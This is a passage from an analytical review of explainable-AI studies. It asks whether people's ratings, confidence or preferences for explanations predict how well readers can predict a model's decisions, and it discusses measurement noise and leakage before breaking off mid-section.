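The level of these percentages depends on the adjustments in the regression, so only the differences between them mean much, and all of them are under 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, adding new information even seems to lower accuracy.

Pairs of qualities did little better than single ones. The largest effect was for explanations that were grammatical and gave away the answer, but the uncertainty was more than twice as large as the effect. Joshi and colleagues conclude that neither single qualities nor pairs are enough to identify a useful explanation.

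They did find one favourable combination, with an estimated 53% chance of success. It has every quality except support for the model's answer and freedom from irrelevant inventions. But eight yes-or-no qualities can combine in 256 ways, so one good result could easily be luck. It would be more convincing if it held up on a new set of explanations. The raters also disagreed a lot about which qualities each explanation had, making any real effect harder to detect.

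One explanation in the useful group addressed whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It gives the movement's start as the late 1600s and Capone's birth year as 1888. The movement began around 1920, so a rater should mark the explanation as factually wrong. But people who read it still reached the correct answer, that he could have, because the false date also comes before his death.

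Joshi and colleagues scored people on giving the correct answer, which probably explains why support for the model's answer made no difference. The three models were right on only 57% to 67% of the questions. When a model was wrong, an explanation that argued well for its answer would lead people away from the correct one. If people had been scored on naming the model's answer, supporting that answer and giving it away would probably both have ranked near the top. The results are about whether explanations teach people facts, so they apply to reproduction accuracy only where the model is right.

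### Confidence without much accuracy

In more recent experiments, researchers have asked readers how confident they are in their own predictions. Confidence is close to actionability in the selection sense, though it isn't quite a rating of the explanation.

Hong and Roth's 28 participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before each guess about what GPT-4 would answer to a follow-up question. Without explanations, their confidence averaged 3.21, and 61.4% of their guesses were right. With explanations, their confidence rose to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses over 700 questions.

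Some of the jump in confidence may come from seeing the same questions twice, since everyone answered them first without explanations and people may feel surer the second time they think about something. Repetition may also have affected how hard people found the task, which Hong and Roth measured only through the confidence question.

Participants also wrote down how they reached each guess, and some notes show that the explanations misled them. In one case, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of people abandoning a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

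Two language models that did the same task seemed to benefit much more, gaining about 31 and 15 points on average. Unlike people, they could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. For example, when GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and predicted its answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. But the share of questions it guessed on also rose, from 76.8% to 91.9%. Among those questions, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%, about the same improvement as people showed. So here too, much of the explanations' effect was to make the reader more willing to commit to an answer.

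None of this shows whether confidence predicts accuracy, because overconfident people can still be right more often when they are more confident, as in Trout's betting example. Hong and Roth collected a confidence rating for every guess but don't report how those ratings related to accuracy.

### Guessing what a Pacman agent wants

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) do report it in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, which aims to explain AI agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.) They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' behaviour and asked which goal each agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the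 time.

Naming a goal is similar, though not identical, to naming a decision, because people had to work out something about the agent that they could not see. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per kind. The four kinds were a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training, a description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps, a sentence giving its next action, and a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

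People rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Few chose the extremes, so the table combines the two lowest levels into one group and the two highest into another.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% of 37 | 49% of 92 | 57% of 271 | 53% |
| Expected rewards | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 180 | 35% |
| Next action | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 28% of 220 | 29% |
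| Heatmap | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 188 | 23% |
| All four | 29% of 273 | 33% of 468 | 38% of 859 | 35% |

People felt confident about more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. Confident answers were still right 9 percentage points more often than unconfident ones.

About half of that difference comes from the kind of explanation. With the videos, people felt confident more often and also gave more correct answers. If confidence had not predicted accuracy at all within each kind, confident answers would still have been right 36.5% of the time and unconfident ones 32.0%. The remaining difference, about 4.5 points, is what confidence adds once we know which kind of explanation someone saw.

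Most of this comes from the videos, where accuracy rises steadily with confidence, from 38% to 57%. For the sentences about the next action, accuracy falls from 33% among unconfident people to 28% among confident ones, which Towers and colleagues describe as a reversed relation. The difference would vanish if unconfident people had got three fewer answers right, so I think this is weak evidence of a reversal.

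After using each kind of explanation, people also rated how easy it had made the task and how well they had understood it. Towers and colleagues found that neither rating correlated with accuracy. On average, people rated videos 3.23 out of 5 for ease and next-action sentences 3.06, but they were right 53% of the time with the videos and 29% with the sentences. Even among people who rated the two the same, accuracy differed between them by about 20 percentage points.

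This makes sense if people were rating how easy the explanation was to read. A sentence saying that Ms. Pacman will move left is easy to understand, but it gives little idea of the agent's goal, because an agent might move left to reach a dot, escape from a ghost or run into one. The explanation of expected rewards got the lowest scores for ease and understanding but came second for accuracy. Anyone who noticed the sign of the numbers could identify one of the goals, since only the agent trying to lose a life had negative expected rewards.

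### When there is something to understand

Confidence was most informative with the videos, the only explanations that clearly helped for every goal. Baer and colleagues found a similar pattern with satisfaction ratings. They varied how much of each curve's highlight covered the part that decided the simulated AI's classification. At the end, participants rated the explanations on five items from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

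| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

When the highlights were fully correct, the correlations between the five ratings and participants' accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, which is higher than the typical result in reading research. In the other groups they were mostly close to zero. (Each participant rated the explanations as a whole, so these correlations compare readers with one another, not single explanations.)

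Part of the reason is that ratings can't predict luck. Someone who guesses on all 20 trials has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct highlights, scores varied only slightly more than that, so there were hardly any real differences between participants for the ratings to predict. But luck can't be the full explanation, because most of the correlations had already disappeared with 85% correct highlights, where scores still varied a good deal more than luck would produce.

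Participants also didn't seem to notice when they had no useful information. In the group with 55% correct highlights, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group predicted its decisions little better than chance. In the group with fully correct highlights, 59% agreed. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. The other 11 named a wrong pattern or none, so people's own accounts of what they understood can also leave out an ability they have.

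Ratings can follow performance when explanations differ a lot in quality. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people used explanations to find their way through maps they could only partly see. A computer model classified the explanations as bad, medium or good by how much each should help someone with incomplete information. Helpfulness ratings rose by about 18 points with each step up in quality, and people also took more efficient routes with the better explanations. This is the clearest favourable result, but it is limited to navigation and doesn't show whether ratings would distinguish between two good explanations.

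*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that actionable explanations significantly improved people's scores on a task. But in the survey at the end, ratings did not differ significantly between people who had received those explanations, people who had received placebo explanations and people who had received none, so a researcher with only the survey might have missed the improvement.

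The two studies may differ because people in the navigation study could compare bad explanations with good ones, as Yang and colleagues' participants could. Someone in a placebo group has never seen a better explanation, so they may be quite satisfied with a poor one.

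## Whether the best-rated kinds of explanation produce the most accurate readers

Kinds of explanation should be easier to compare than single explanations, because the effects of unusual raters and lucky guesses average out over a few hundred cases. But most studies compare only two or three kinds, so ranking them by rating and by accuracy can still give the same order by chance.

### Explanations by people and by GPT-2

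Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared people's explanations with those of GPT-2, an early language model. Their reader was BERT, another small language model, which they trained to answer five-option common-sense questions from a dataset called ECQA. BERT saw one option at a time, together with an explanation, and classified the option as right or wrong. Its answer was the option it scored highest.

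The explanations came from people, who wrote them when the dataset was made, and from two GPT-2 models. One model had learned only to write explanations, while the other had also learned to classify the option. For 200 random samples, three of the researchers saw the correct label and answered yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it gave a valid path of reasoning to that label.

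| Source of explanations | Valid | Factually correct | Adds new information | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 28.5% | 44.3% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, both tasks | 10.7% | 33.3% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| No explanation | | | | 33.8% |

The paper's title refers to the two GPT-2 models. Raters found the first model's explanations valid almost three times as often as the second's, yet BERT was slightly less accurate with the first model's. People's explanations had the highest validity and also the highest accuracy, by 48 points. Across the three sources, the correlation between validity and accuracy is 0.88, so the same figures could have supported a title with the opposite message, though three sources are too few to establish either.

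Even the agreement on people's explanations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who wrote them knew which option was correct and the GPT-2 models didn't. Some of the human explanations, such as "Poverty is not an appropriate option", do little except reveal the label. BERT could learn to recognise this wording without following any reasoning. The raters and BERT may therefore both have responded mainly to whether the writer knew the answer.

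Kunz and colleagues suggest that the lower-rated GPT-2 model did just as well because false information can still be useful to a classifier if it is new. In one question, an archaeologist sees artifacts that he knows are fake, and the option being considered is that he feels "painful memories". The higher-rated model's explanation is that painful memories are not a feeling, which is reasonable but mostly repeats words that BERT already has. The lower-rated model's explanation is that a person who fears being embarrassed is called a bad person. A rater has to reject this, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might lead BERT to a better answer. The lower-rated model did add new information more often, and 63.7% of the explanations that raters marked as adding something were factually wrong.

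Kunz and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. It also depends on how they trained the reader. When BERT had learned only from people's explanations, it was right 25.3% of the time with the first model's explanations and 23.1% with the second's, which is worse than with no explanation. It reached 46% only after training on GPT-2's explanations, which presumably taught it which parts to ignore. A customer reading a bank's explanation has had no such training, so the 25.3% and 23.1% may be the better guide, and they are at least in the same order as the ratings.

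The second model may also have sometimes explained a wrong answer of its own. Raters, who saw the correct label, would mark such an explanation as invalid even if it accurately gave the model's reasons. BERT's target was also the correct label so, as in Joshi and colleagues' study, nobody tested whether the explanations revealed the model's own answer.

On a second dataset, e-SNLI, the reader has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters judged about two thirds of each GPT-2 model's explanations valid (67.0% and 68.8%). BERT was right about 86% of the time with either model's explanations, but 89.8% of the time without any. So explanations that raters mostly judged valid made the reader about 3 points less accurate, while on ECQA explanations with a validity of 10.7% made it 13 points more accurate. This doesn't show that worse explanations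 help more, because the two datasets differ greatly in difficulty. But raters judging validity don't consider how well the reader would do without the explanation, and on e-SNLI BERT already did well enough alone that explanations could add little.

The three raters also disagreed most about the best explanations. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement on validity for ECQA was 0.48 and 0.43 for the GPT-2 explanations, but only 0.18 for explanations written by people. For people's explanations on e-SNLI, it was -0.06. If this is typical, raters can agree on which explanations are bad, but comparing several good kinds would require many more than three raters.

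### Placebo explanations

Placebo explanations allow a cleaner test because researchers know in advance which explanations contain information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the study in which final ratings didn't distinguish between the groups, taught people two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. Participants recruited online solved up to ten practice puzzles. When they made a mistake, a computer agent recommended the best move. One group got only the recommendation, and another also got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group got an actionable explanation, for example that the move forks the king and rook with a pawn. Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help.

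The score for each puzzle combined moves and time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

In the test, the average score was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with none. For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 48 and 41 seconds. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. During practice, the placebo group had scored highest, at 0.130, so anyone judging the explanations by practice scores would have chosen the placebos.

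These averages leave out attempts that people didn't finish, that took more than five minutes or that included more than ten mistakes. Only 208 of 371 test attempts remained, from 70 people. Based on the counts in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the share of attempts that remained was almost the same in all three groups, between 55.6% and 56.8%. So actionable explanations didn't help more people complete the puzzles within these limits, but those who did were faster and made fewer mistakes.

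The same team then ran a larger and simpler experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people at what age various imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends mostly on how long the person will live, and for couples also on what each spouse is entitled to. For a single person with a long lifespan, the placebo explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

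Each of the three groups had 63 people. They practised on ten scenarios and then did ten more without explanations.

| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

The actionable group again clearly beat the placebo group. Its lead over the group without explanations was not quite significant when measured in years, but was significant when measured by the bonuses people earned for accurate answers.

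At the end, participants rated the agent and its explanations on 7-point scales. Satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent in the two groups that received explanations, so any difference was very probably under half a point. This is stronger evidence of similarity than merely failing to find a difference. But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration with it, and an empty explanation might not reduce that enjoyment.

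In a second rating, which Shymanski and colleagues call explanatory power, people judged whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and given them insight for future ones. This rating was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for actionable explanations, but the difference was not significant. A study with 63 people in each group has only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. So people may well have ranked the two kinds correctly on the question closest to the explanations' purpose. In the chess study, though, the same rating was slightly higher for the placebos.

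People who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors. A person's average error had a correlation of -0.32 with their rating of explanatory power and -0.39 with their satisfaction with the practice section, but only -0.07 with their satisfaction with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people's ratings reflect how well they did more than which kind of explanation they got.

This correlation probably overstates how well ratings given before the test would predict accuracy. Participants gave their ratings after the test, which had shown them the best age, their own error and their bonus after every answer. Someone who has just missed out on bonuses is unlikely to agree that the practice section prepared her well.

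Neither experiment separates reproducing the system's decision from doing the task well. Each chess puzzle had one best sequence of moves, which the agent recommended. In the pension study, a public online calculator supplied both the agent's decisions and the correct answers. A strong chess player or a pension adviser could have done very well without thinking about the system. Participants learned some chess and some financial planning from explanations that the researchers had written themselves. That knowledge would help them predict a system's correct decisions but not its mistakes.

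### A preference that changed with the task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a simulated AI that classified photos of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised, some of them wrongly. For example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

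In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds and then said which AI they preferred.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
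| **Deciding with the AI's advice** | | |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people had to predict the AI's decision, they preferred explanations that showed similar meals to those that listed ingredients, but they predicted equally well with both. When they had to decide for themselves, they preferred the ingredient list, although they caught more of the AI's errors with similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

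The results for the second task look worse for people's preferences than they are. The AI was right three times out of four, so overall accuracy was

$$0.75 \times 0.78 + 0.25 \times 0.63 \approx 0.74$$

with similar meals, and about 0.73 with ingredient lists. The two kinds were equally good on average. They differed in how often people went along with the AI. Because the question had only two possible answers, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. By that count, people agreed with the AI about 74% of the time when they saw ingredients and 68% of the time when they saw similar meals. They preferred the kind that more often left them agreeing with the AI, which is a bad sign if the purpose of an explanation is to help people notice errors.

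Nobody did the prediction task without explanations, so it is unclear whether either kind helped at all. Participants were told the true fat content of every meal, so someone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its decisions. Participants predicted only 64%. If neither kind of explanation helped, the preference between them could hardly have predicted accuracy.

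The reversal of the preference is the more useful finding. Buçinca and colleagues think it comes from attention, because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict its decisions but can make their own after a quick look. They found some further evidence for this when 8 of 11 people who thought aloud while making their own decisions preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Ratings may therefore depend on what the raters are doing, so a company should at least collect them from people who are using the explanations as its customers would.

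### Counterfactual and causal explanations

The next comparison changes the form of the explanation but keeps its content almost the same. Suppose an app tells Elliot that he is under the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation is that he is under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. A counterfactual explanation is that he would be over it if he had drunk on an empty stomach.

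Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested counterfactual and causal explanations with 127 volunteers, who first guessed the app's decisions with feedback and explanations and then predicted new ones without either. Participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more, but predicted the app's decisions no better after seeing them. They did predict more accurately after counterfactual explanations than after a bare statement of the decision. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated app for insulin doses. People given rules contrasting the app's decision with an alternative felt they understood the app better than people given no explanation did, but they were no better at predicting its decisions and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

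Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, got the same result as Warren and colleagues when people rated each explanation separately. Warren and colleagues' questionnaire had asked about the explanations as a whole, which may have been too general. Celar and Byrne therefore had 177 participants rate the helpfulness of each explanation as they read it, for 16 cases, before predicting the app's decisions in 16 new ones. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as clearly more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the decisions equally well after either kind.

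In a second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether they would be prepared to drive. This time their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations. They also tended to prefer counterfactual explanations, so preference and accuracy ranked the explanations in the same order, but the preference was weaker than before and just missed significance (p = 0.068).

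That average combines cases with different results. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the person was under the limit, and causal ones helped more when the person was over it. In both cases, the more useful explanation mentioned being over the limit, and Celar and Byrne suggest that people pay more attention to a bad outcome. If so, the best design would use both forms, and asking people which form they prefer overall would not reveal that.

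Celar and Byrne also compared two topics. Half of the participants saw the alcohol app, and the other half saw an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same cases and logic under unfamiliar names. For example, a full or empty stomach became a technical rating. In two further experiments, both apps always gave the opposite of the correct decision, along with an explanation that matched it.

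| What participants did | People | App's decisions | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | Explanations rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the app | 177 | Correct | 66% | 56% | Alcohol |
| Decided for themselves | 173 | Correct | 63% | 57% | Alcohol |
| Predicted the app | 184 | Reversed | 42% | 52% | Chemicals |
| Decided for themselves | 186 | Reversed | 43% | 53% | Chemicals |

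(Accuracy always means agreement with the app, even when the app was wrong, and guessing would give 50%.)

Ratings and accuracy agree in all four experiments here, and they change direction together. But this is probably because both depended on how well the app matched what people already believed about alcohol, rather than on anything the explanations taught them. When the app was reversed, people still predicted what a sensible app would do. Without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the explanations.

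People were more confident about alcohol than about chemicals in every experiment, including those in which they matched the app less than half the time. So people's ratings of the explanations were a better warning of their errors on the reversed app than their confidence was.

### Several kinds of explanation for the same model

In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared more kinds of explanation. They built a chatbot that explains the decisions of three language classifiers, one of which flags offensive posts. Ten students tried the chatbot and marked its responses as helpful or not. Then six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, tried to guess the classifiers' decisions. For each decision, they read explanations one at a time until they felt ready to guess, and afterwards marked which explanations had helped.

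| Kind of explanation | Helpful, according to students | Helpful, according to readers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in plain language | 62.5% | 68.4% | 94.7% |
| Most important words | 42.3% | 82.9% | 91.4% |
| Similar examples | 45.6% | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| Edited text meant to change the decision | 27.0% | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Small change that fools the classifier | 40.0% | 56.0% | 84.0% |

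Feldhus and colleagues say that the guesses fit the ratings, which is broadly true. The rank correlation between ratings and accuracy is 0.8 for both the students and the readers. Two unrelated rankings of five kinds of explanation would agree at least that well about one time in fifteen.

But the differences in accuracy are small. The percentages suggest that people used each kind only about 20 to 40 times, so a few wrong guesses separate the best from the worst. Readers also saw about four explanations before each guess, and a correct guess counted in favour of all of them. So a useless explanation could score well because a better one came before it, which makes the kinds look more alike than they are.

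The agreement at the ends of the list is fairly easy to explain. The edited texts did badly partly because the program that produced them often failed to find an edit that changed the decision, and people could see that the explanation had failed. The reasons in plain language came from a model that already knew the classifier's decision, so they could reveal it. For example, a reader told that a post contains several insults can easily guess that the classifier called it offensive.

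The list of important words is the exception. Only 42% of the students' ratings of it were favourable, but readers found it helpful 83% of the time. The students judged each response by itself, while the readers combined several explanations to work out a decision. As with the photos of meals, people rated the same kind of explanation quite differently when they used it for a different purpose.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked people to predict an agent's next action, so the explanation couldn't simply contain the answer. Their agents move through a grid of rooms, clearing rubble and rescuing victims. Some explore every room first, while others clear rubble as soon as they find it. The 29 participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation of its latest action and then predicted again.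 In a separate task, they said which of two explanations was more helpful.

The main method, called Path, first builds a decision tree that imitates the agent. A language model then receives the branch of the tree that leads to the current action and turns it into an explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives:

- State, in which the language model sees samples of the agent's past behaviour instead of the branch
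- Template, which puts the branch into words mechanically
- Human, in which an expert writes the explanation

Path explanations raised accuracy significantly compared with State, Template and no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, depending on the comparison, though the figures are matched to different comparisons in the main text and the appendix. Even the smallest of these effects is large, since multiplying the odds by 4 would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 80%.

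Preferences matched accuracy in only one of the three comparisons between kinds of explanation. People strongly preferred Path to Template and also predicted more accurately with Path. They had no significant preference between Path and State, although they predicted much more accurately with Path. They preferred the expert's explanations to Path, although accuracy with the two didn't differ significantly. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate, because only 16 pairs of predictions differed and the reported p-value implies that they split 10 to 6. The expert's explanations may have led to more accurate predictions than Path, or slightly less accurate ones.

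The comparison of Path and State is the most troubling for anyone relying on raters, because the difference in accuracy was large and participants had both explanations in front of them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a State explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but liked it just as much or more because it could have been true of some other agent. For example, an engineer who moves one room to the east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. The language model tends to explain the move by the rubble. In a separate check of 20 ambiguous moves by agents that explore first, none of the State explanations identified the strategy. The rubble explanation fits the move the participant has just seen, but it leads to the wrong prediction when the agent passes the rubble and keeps exploring.

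Participants were also unable to recognise false statements in the explanations. Their judgements of whether an explanation contained an invented fact had no significant relation to whether it did. They could see and dislike Template's mechanical wording, but they had no similar way to see that State was describing the wrong agent.

None of these studies found that people clearly preferred a kind of explanation that left readers clearly less accurate overall. Where ratings and accuracy ranked the kinds differently, people usually preferred one of two kinds that worked about equally well, or had no preference when one worked better. Choosing the best-rated kind would therefore rarely have reduced readers' accuracy much in these experiments, but the ratings gave no reason to replace placebos with real explanations or State with Path. Ratings identified the better kind most reliably when the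 other was visibly poor, and Yang and colleagues' voters were likewise most reliable when one method was far ahead. Several of the apparent ties come from small samples, however, so some may hide real differences in either direction.

| Study | Rating | Reader's task | Did the two orders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | Validity | Choose the correct answer (BERT) | Yes for people against GPT-2, no between the two GPT-2 models |
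| *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* | Satisfaction, explanatory power | Solve chess puzzles | No, only scores differed |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Satisfaction, explanatory power | Choose a pension age | No for satisfaction with the agent, unclear for explanatory power |
| Buçinca and colleagues, first task | Preference | Predict the AI's decision | No, accuracy was equal |
| Buçinca and colleagues, second task | Preference | Decide with the AI's advice | No, and the preferred kind was worse when the AI erred |
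| Warren and colleagues | Satisfaction, trust | Predict the app's decision | No between counterfactual and causal, where accuracy was equal |
| Celar and Byrne, correct app | Helpfulness | Predict the app's decision | No between counterfactual and causal, yes between subjects |
| Celar and Byrne, correct app | Helpfulness | Make one's own decision | Yes, though weakly between counterfactual and causal |
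| Feldhus and colleagues | Helpfulness | Guess the classifier's decision | Mostly, with small differences in accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference | Predict the agent's next action | In one of three comparisons |

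## Whether faulty measurement hides or creates the gap

Ratings may predict accuracy even if the studies were too small or too crude to detect it. But some faults in a study can make ratings and accuracy agree even when the explanation has taught the reader nothing about the model.

### Unreliable ratings and lucky guesses

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than noise. Noise weakens correlations. If ratings have reliability $R_1$ and accuracy has reliability $R_2$, then

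$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) uses this formula to work out how many participants psychologists need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, they need 84 people if both measures are perfectly reliable and 239 if both have a reliability of 0.6.

A single guess about a model's decision is much less reliable than that. Suppose that explanations lead readers to the right guess 65% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between explanations. A guess is either right or wrong, so its variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.228. Differences between explanations account for only 0.15², or about 0.023, of that variance, and luck accounts for the rest. The reliability of one guess is therefore about 0.10.

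Averaging helps. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of $k$ judgements that each have reliability $R$ has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With four guesses per explanation, reliability rises from 0.10 to about 0.30. For ratings, we can take 0.48, which is how well Kunz and colleagues' raters agreed about one GPT-2 model's explanations. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as

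$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.30} \approx 0.23$$

Noisy measurement would make a strong relation look weak. Averaging three raters' scores increases the reliability of the ratings from 0.48 to about 0.73, but the observed correlation only increases to 0.28 because the guesses are still noisy.

| Raters per explanation | Guesses per explanation | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
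| 1 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.39 |

Accuracy gain is usually even harder to measure than accuracy, since it is the difference between two noisy numbers. In one task that Hedge and colleagues studied, people indicated which way an arrow pointed while the symbols around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. When they repeated it three weeks later, the reliability of their response times was 0.74 in one condition and 0.66 in the other, but only 0.40 for the difference between the two conditions. A researcher who finds that ratings predict accuracy but not accuracy gain may just have a poor measure of the gain.

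Measurement noise could plausibly explain Hase and Bansal's null result for single ratings and single guesses. With reliabilities of 0.48 and 0.10, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.13, well within the range their intervals allow. Noise is a poor explanation for Chen and colleagues' average correlation of 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Even if both of their measures had a reliability of only 0.10, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to just 0.12.

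Corrections like this are risky, though. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tasks with realistic amounts of noise. In one example with 200 people, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. When they simulated a true correlation of 0.80 many times and corrected each result for noise, the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

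Rouder and colleagues also point out that recruiting more people doesn't remove the downward bias. It only makes researchers more confident in a number that is too low. To reduce the bias, they need more trials per person. In studies of explanations, they would need more guesses about each explanation, not just more explanations.

Noise can also exaggerate a relation. Hedge and colleagues note that it occasionally makes a correlation much too high, and that journals prefer significant results. In a comparison of five methods, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, any significant result will be at least almost three times the true value.

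### Too little variation to predict

Ratings can't predict differences in accuracy when accuracy hardly varies. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people predicted whether a classifier would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. Each person spent about 90 minutes on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. They could edit a review and watch the classifier's output change, and most groups also saw highlighted words during practice. Still, average accuracy in the seven groups ranged only from 53.1% to 60.5%, where guessing would give 50%. None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy.

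Arora and colleagues didn't collect ratings, but we can estimate how well ratings could have done. Someone with a 57% chance of being right on each of 30 guesses will score within about 9 points of 57% two times out of three. If people's real ability varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of their scores would be

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 9^2} = 0.10$$

Even a perfectly reliable rating with a true correlation of 0.6 would then show a correlation of only 0.19.

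People did learn from some of the explanations. Arora and colleagues also asked them to edit each review so that the classifier became less confident in its decision. One group had practised with highlights and a list of the 20 words most typical of each class, taken from a simpler model that imitated the classifier. In the test, without this help, they lowered the classifier's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for people who had never seen explanations. But they predicted the classifier's decisions correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the group without explanations. If raters had liked the word list, a researcher who looked only at predictions would have concluded that the raters were wrong.

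Comparing only good explanations also weakens correlations. Suppose that ratings and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6 across explanations of all qualities, and that a researcher selects a set in which accuracy varies only half as much. If the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation in that set is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.6^2}} \approx 0.35$$

A narrow range of quality could partly explain why ratings separated good explanations from bad ones in the navigation study but didn't identify the best of Chen and colleagues' four. A narrow range isn't always a fault in the study, however. A developer choosing among ten competent drafts faces one too, so the lower correlation is the one that matters to her.

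### Explanations that give the decision away

Leakage can have the opposite effect from noise by creating agreement between ratings and accuracy. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. The options are a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. A model's explanation is that a garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses. This is a terrible reason, but anyone who reads it will know that the model chose the garage. A rater who knows the model's answer can also see that the explanation supports it.

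Leakage alone could produce a correlation as high as those in the reading research. Suppose that half of all explanations leak. Their average rating is 6, and readers name the right decision 95% of the time. The others have an average rating of 4, and readers are right 60% of the time. Within each half, ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have nothing to do with accuracy. Leakage then accounts for 50% of the variation in ratings and about 18% of the variation in guesses, and the formula for a common cause gives

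$$r = \sqrt{0.50 \times 0.18} = 0.30$$

Hase and colleagues' adjusted score is designed to remove this effect. It works as follows:

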